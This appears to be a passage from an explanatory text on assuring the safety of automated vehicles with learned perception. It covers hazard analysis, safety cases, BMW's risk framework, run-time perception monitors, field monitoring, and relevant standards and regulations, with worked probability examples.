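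For a learned controller that has no modules, engineers can divide the task instead. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) did this for a delivery drone trained by trial and error, splitting its mission into takeoff and open flight, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They propose testing each phase under systematic disturbances, such as hiding up to half of the field of view, delaying the sensor data by up to five frames, or adding wind of up to 40 miles an hour. Developers then use the failures to change the training, for example by including more wind or penalising hard landings.

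These tests partly replace the analysts' reasoning about why an unsafe action might occur. Engineers could test the driving software in the same way, by varying the light and the height of the parked car and counting how often information about the man reaches the planner too late. This would give a failure rate for each combination and might reveal combinations the analysts would have missed. To estimate the probability of failure on the road, engineers would still need to know how common each combination is. Engineers also choose which disturbances to test, and Senczyszyn and colleagues say that people still have to interpret the results and that the method cannot guarantee safety.

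### Finding hazards before a crash

Any of these methods is easy to fit to an accident that has already happened. An analyst who knows about the Tempe crash will think of a person crossing away from a crosswalk and notice that a one-second delay before braking is an unsafe control action of the "wrong time" type. Waymo's school bus defect is also easy to describe now, but finding it in August 2025 would have required someone to see that a new method of predicting traffic could interfere with an older rule about priority vehicles.

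To compare the methods fairly, researchers would give separate teams the same design documents and number of hours, assign each team one method, and count the hazards each team found. The hours need to be equal because STPA takes longer, so a longer list may only reflect more work. Someone would then have to check the lists against what happened on the road. Kramer and colleagues' motorway system was only a concept, so it has no road record.

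Even with a real fleet, that check could underrate a good method. If a team finds a hazard and the developers remove it, that hazard causes no crashes, so the incident record will contain mainly the hazards that the team missed. Teams could instead analyse an older vehicle without seeing its incident record. The Tempe car would be a good candidate because the NTSB described its software in detail, but it would be hard to find safety engineers who do not already know about its crash.

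## Safety cases that combine causal and statistical evidence

Hazard analysis identifies ways a car could hurt someone, and tests on labelled images produce error rates. A manufacturer can't decide from either alone whether to release the car. Engineers therefore write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with a claim about the whole vehicle, for example that it injures fewer people than human drivers do on the same roads, and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with a test result, an analysis or a record of how the work was done.

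Most of the smaller claims need both causal and statistical evidence. To support a claim that a car stops for partly hidden people at dusk, engineers can count misses in a test. But they also need a reason to believe that the test included the conditions that cause misses, and that the result will hold on streets where they haven't tested the car.

### Burton's four categories of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for a machine-learned component into four categories. Together they have to support the conclusion that the component meets its acceptance criterion, a conclusion nobody can check directly.

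| Category | Example for half-hidden pedestrians at dusk | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Count the misses in a representative test | An estimate, usually too coarse for a very low target |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Measure misses separately by light and occlusion, and check whether they come singly or in runs | Where the failures are, and which of them matter |
| Operation-time measures | Compare the camera's detections with the radar's | Fewer errors reach the planner |
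| Design-time measures | Add dusk images and retrain | The network makes fewer errors |

The second category also includes robustness, meaning how far an image can change before the output becomes wrong, and methods for examining the inside of the network, such as maps of the image regions that influenced an output. Burton treats these maps as supporting evidence because they do not directly measure any cause of failure.

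The important figure for operation-time measures is diagnostic coverage, the share of a given type of error that the measure catches. False alarms are fairly easy to catch. For example, a simple plausibility check can discard a "pedestrian" that crosses the road at 80 km/h. A missed pedestrian leaves no output to check, so engineers need a second source of information, which may not exist for some misses. Burton therefore suggests that developers may do better to train a network to miss fewer people, even if it then produces some sporadic false alarms, because later software can filter those out.

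An invented example shows how the categories depend on each other. Suppose that the target is one missed pedestrian in a million encounters and that the camera network misses 100 in a million. A comparison with the radar then has to catch 99 per cent of the camera's misses. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need about 300 misses, all of which the radar catches. If they wait for these misses to happen on the road, they need about 3 million encounters. Testing the complete system directly would take just as many, so dividing the claim into two parts does not reduce the amount of road testing.

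Engineers save effort only if they know what makes the camera fail. If half-hidden people at dusk cause most of its misses, and it misses 20 per cent of such people, engineers can stage 1,500 of these encounters on a test track and expect 300 misses. The statistical result then depends on two causal claims, that the radar performs equally well on the track and on the street, and that the camera's remaining misses are harmless. If a tenth of the camera's misses come from some other condition that also defeats the radar, those alone amount to 10 in a million, ten times the target.

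Burton describes the final step, from this evidence to the acceptance criterion, as a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as possible. He gives no figures for how small it can be, and his sample analysis of a pedestrian detector lists no operation-time measure against wrong classifications. He expects that for many applications engineers will have to restrict where the system operates or how often it is available before they can make a convincing argument.

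### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case can report a low failure rate and still be wrong because one of its assumptions is false. Burton and Herd (2023) call this kind of doubt assurance uncertainty. In their model, as Nolte and colleagues describe it, this is uncertainty about how much confidence a claim deserves, and it comes from the complexity of the environment and the system and from the limits of what the system can observe. For a learned component, engineers must argue that they have defined the inputs and requirements well enough, that the data sets cover those inputs, and that the trained model performs well enough on them. An error in any of these arguments can undermine the safety case.

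Nolte and colleagues express assurance uncertainty as residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. A simple calculation shows how large its share can be. Suppose that a safety case gives a failure rate of 1 in a million encounters, and that an assessor is 99 per cent sure the argument is sound. If it is unsound, the assessor thinks the true rate could be 1 in 1,000. The expected rate is then

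0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. Improving the detector until the calculated rate halves would lower the total only to about 10.5 in a million, while halving the doubt would lower it to about 6.

Nobody can measure the 1 per cent, because no large collection of similar safety cases with known outcomes exists. But the calculation suggests that once the estimated failure rate is very low, engineers gain more by testing the assumptions than by repeating a test that relies on them.

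### BMW's safety framework

BMW's traffic-jam system has Level 3 automation, so the driver must still take over when asked. Werling and colleagues say their framework underpinned the system's development, release and regulatory approval. They use invented or simplified numbers in their examples, which explain the method but are not evidence of the car's safety.

The framework requires a positive risk balance, meaning that for each level of injury, the system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, with an added safety factor. Werling and colleagues count only crashes that the system causes, and exclude collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. Waymo's published comparison includes all crashes.

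Werling and colleagues start their analysis from dangerous behaviour of the vehicle, such as failing to brake, without considering the cause. They consider this sufficient at first, because no type of cause can be ruled out for most such behaviours. They separate the causes later, when they decide how to deal with them.

| Source of risk | Treatment | Probability calculated? |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware faults | Fault trees with component failure rates, at the higher integrity levels | Yes |
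| Software faults | The development rules of ISO 26262 | No |
| Performance limits of perception and control | Track tests, fleet data and simulation | Yes |
| Gaps in the specification | Systematic search for hazards, then field monitoring | No |

One example concerns a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the car's path. The rate of injuries from this scenario is

λ = (rate of the scenario) × P(car fails to react) × P(collision) × P(injury).

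The car meets such a vehicle once every 50 hours. If it fails to react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore cause a death every 500 hours. If the designers allow one death per billion hours from this scenario, the car may fail to react in at most 1 encounter in 2 million.

To estimate failure probabilities, Werling and colleagues use

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2),

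which never gives zero, however well a test goes. Demonstrating 1 in 2 million for the complete car would take about 2 million encounters without a failure. But the car brakes if two of its three sensor channels demand it. If the channels fail independently, each may fail about 4 times in 10,000, and about 2,450 staged encounters without a failure are enough. The designers have thus derived a target for each perception channel from a target for the vehicle.

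That result depends on the channels failing independently, which no test of this size can check precisely enough. If 1 in 800 of a channel's failures came from a cause that disabled all three channels, the vote would fail twice as often as calculated. Engineers would have about a 1 in 800 chance of seeing even one such shared failure in 2,450 encounters. Werling and colleagues rely on the different sensor types and separate training data to support the assumption, but acknowledge that the strength of any remaining dependence is hard to estimate from so few failures.

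The model covers smaller errors in more detail, because a late detection can still reduce the speed of a crash. It includes the distance at which each channel detects the vehicle, and how this distance varies with speed and with the vehicle's position and angle. A simulation then draws 100,000 random encounters from these distributions. In the example, it gives 1.12 severe or fatal injuries per million hours. This exceeds the limit for all scenarios together, which is 0.15, an invented rate for human drivers.

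The designers then find that the result depends mainly on the car's own speed. At higher speeds, the channels detect the vehicle later and the car needs more room to stop. Lowering the system's top speed would make it unavailable too often, and shortening the delay in the sensor software would cause false braking. But fleet data show that vehicles stop between lanes because the neighbouring lane is congested. The designers therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic next to it. The injury rate alone would have shown that something had to change, but the designers needed the causal analysis to find a change that kept the system useful.

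The two sources of risk without a calculated probability are harder to judge. Werling and colleagues say that no method they know of can guarantee a complete list of hazards, and that there is no broadly accepted statistical method for software reliability. The claim that software faults are rare enough therefore relies on experience with earlier projects. The final figure is an estimate of the risk from known scenarios in a car whose software works as specified. The approval is evidence that a regulator accepted this kind of argument for motorway traffic jams, where far fewer scenarios are possible than in a city.

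### Run-time monitors

Some measures used during operation limit the effects of errors whose cause is unknown. One is a safety monitor, which checks while the car is driving whether the system is about to violate a safety requirement and, if so, triggers a response such as braking. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* why monitoring is harder with learned perception than with older machines. A simple monitor can keep a factory robot from hitting people by stopping it whenever a laser measures an obstacle within its braking distance. A car following that rule would hardly move in traffic. To treat a pedestrian differently from a moving vehicle, the car's monitor has to rely on the perception network or determine when the network is wrong.

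The network may be wrong because the image contains a type of object that was not in its training data, such as a dog, or a familiar object in an unfamiliar state, such as an overturned lorry. Fog or a damaged sensor may distort the image, or someone may have altered the scene to cause an error. The network also makes mistakes on familiar inputs. Many researchers test whether a monitor can recognise unfamiliar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues argue that they should instead measure how many wrong outputs the monitor catches, because a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones.

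Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tried to build a monitor that also gives reasons. They ran a published object detector on real driving images and recorded when it missed something. A learning program then sorted the driving conditions into ten groups, each represented by a typical image, and labelled each group reliable or unreliable. The two unreliable groups were city streets on a clear night and city streets on an overcast day, both defined partly by brightness and contrast. The researchers excluded these two groups from the ODD and tested the monitor on new images from the remaining conditions, which made up 87 per cent of the test set.

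They compared it with four other monitors, one of which guessed at random. These are the results for hazardous misses, such as an undetected car directly ahead, as percentages of all images:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
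| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Monitor with reasons | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The new monitor seldom interfered, but it caught none of the hazardous misses, of which there were only about eleven. The neural network caught most of them by rejecting more than three quarters of all images, so a car with that monitor would constantly hand control back to the driver. Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that their monitor increased safety more than the others did, but these figures contradict that. They attribute the lack of improvement to the restricted ODD, which had already removed the worst conditions. The first two columns should add up to the same total for every monitor but don't, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

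The groups of conditions may be more useful than the alarms, because engineers can write them into the ODD. But a group only shows which conditions accompany misses. City streets contain many cars, so crowding may have caused the misses on overcast days, and the detector might do just as badly on a crowded street in sunshine.

Salvi and colleagues also drew up a small safety case for a stopped car ahead. They put the detector's miss rate at 23 per cent of images and assumed that a stopped car appears every 500 metres and that every miss leads to a crash. This gives 0.00051 crashes per image, or about 18 an hour at ten images a second. The last assumption is deliberately cautious, since by their own description a crash takes 14 misses in a row, nine before the tracking software loses the car and five more before it is too late to brake. The chance of 14 in a row would be about 1 in a billion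 if misses were independent from one image to the next, but 23 per cent if they persisted, so the safety case is of little use until someone measures how long misses last.

### Field monitoring

After release, engineers can compare the assumptions in a safety case with what the fleet encounters, without waiting for injuries. In BMW's example, the designers assume that the car encounters a partly blocked lane once in 50 hours. A fleet that drives 10,000 hours should therefore encounter about 200, give or take 28. If it encounters 300, the assumption is wrong, and the risk from this scenario is about 50% higher than the estimate in the safety case. Directly checking the limit of one death in a billion hours would take billions of hours of driving.

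The assumption of independence is harder to check. In a million hours, the fleet would meet about 20,000 blocked lanes. If each channel misses 4 in 10,000, there should be about 24 cases in which one channel fails and the other two detect the vehicle. If the channels fail independently, the chance of even one double miss is about 1 per cent, so a single one would be strong evidence that they do not. If a tenth of each channel's misses also affected another channel, there would be about one double miss. A much weaker dependence would be enough to double the calculated risk, but it would go undetected. The records also can't include any case in which all three channels missed the vehicle, unless the car hit it or the driver noticed.

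Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock, examining every case in which a car brings itself to a controlled stop because the driver has not taken over or something is wrong. If such stops cluster on one stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there. They report that the system is operating "within the expected norms" but give no figures.

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the results. Nolte and colleagues say that evidence against a development assumption must lead to a new assessment and an update. In severe cases, they say, the company should take the whole fleet off the road until it solves the problem. After the school bus violations, Waymo updated its software but refused to stop driving during school hours.

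### Standards and the UN regulation

Several standards now call for an argument of this kind. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case covering a long list of topics but lets the developer choose the methods. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems and also uses a safety case to bring the results together.

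ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on the learned components inside such a system, covering the choice of model type, data, verification and monitoring of the model's performance throughout its life. Its process starts after someone has analysed the safety of the whole vehicle and derived requirements from it. Nolte and colleagues point out that the standard requires traceability between the vehicle's safety and the model's metrics but gives no method for achieving it. Werling and colleagues make much the same criticism and add that its methods do not vary with the integrity level, so they are no stricter for a detector whose failure could kill someone than for a less critical one.

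Werling and colleagues fill this gap for one scenario at a time, as in the example of the partly blocked lane. Nolte and colleagues propose deriving the components' pass marks from a description of what the car must be able to do. They have done this only for their example of the pedestrian between parked cars, and they call for more research on the link to metrics.

Regulators have moved in the same direction. UN Regulation No. 157 (2021) covers automated lane keeping systems such as BMW's and requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in use. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, pass an audit of their safety management and report on how their vehicles perform on the road.

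### Arguing towards a decision already taken

A company usually starts writing a safety case after it has decided to build the car, and often after it has announced a release date. Critics object that the people writing it then look for evidence that supports the release and overlook the rest. A British review found this problem in the safety case for the Nimrod, a conventional patrol aircraft, after one was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and they failed to deal with the hazard that caused the loss.

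The methods described here are open to the same objection. Burton's engineers repeat their cycle until the argument is convincing, and BMW's repeat theirs until they have included all relevant evidence and the simulated risk meets the target. If an unsafe system has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, and the developers test ten versions that are no safer than the first, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. Werling and colleagues also advise engineers to find the cautious assumptions that raise the risk estimate most and replace them with less cautious ones. Data may justify each replacement, but if engineers re-examine only the assumptions that raise the estimate, and not those that lower it, such as independence, the estimate will fall even if the car stays the same.

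One reply is that a company without a safety case would still make the decision, but outsiders would find it harder to see why. In a safety case for BlueCruise, Ford would have had to claim that drivers traveling at more than 65 miles an hour with their hands off the wheel notice stopped vehicles, and an assessor could have asked for the evidence. This check works only if the assessor is independent, has enough time, and can delay the release.

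Developers can also make it harder to argue their way to a pass. Werling and colleagues recommend withholding the final test data from the development team so that the team cannot tune the system to it, even indirectly. Fresh data for every new version would be better still. The 40 per cent in the example applies even then, so the assessor also needs to know how many versions failed. The company could set the acceptance criterion before it sees any results and have a separate team search for conditions that would refute the argument.

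Field monitoring lets the company commit in advance to how it will respond to failures. Before release, BMW's engineers in the example could write down that two sensor channels should almost never miss the same vehicle in the first million hours, and that the company will switch the system off if they do. After a double miss, someone might still argue that it was a special case, but they would have to argue against the company's own rule.
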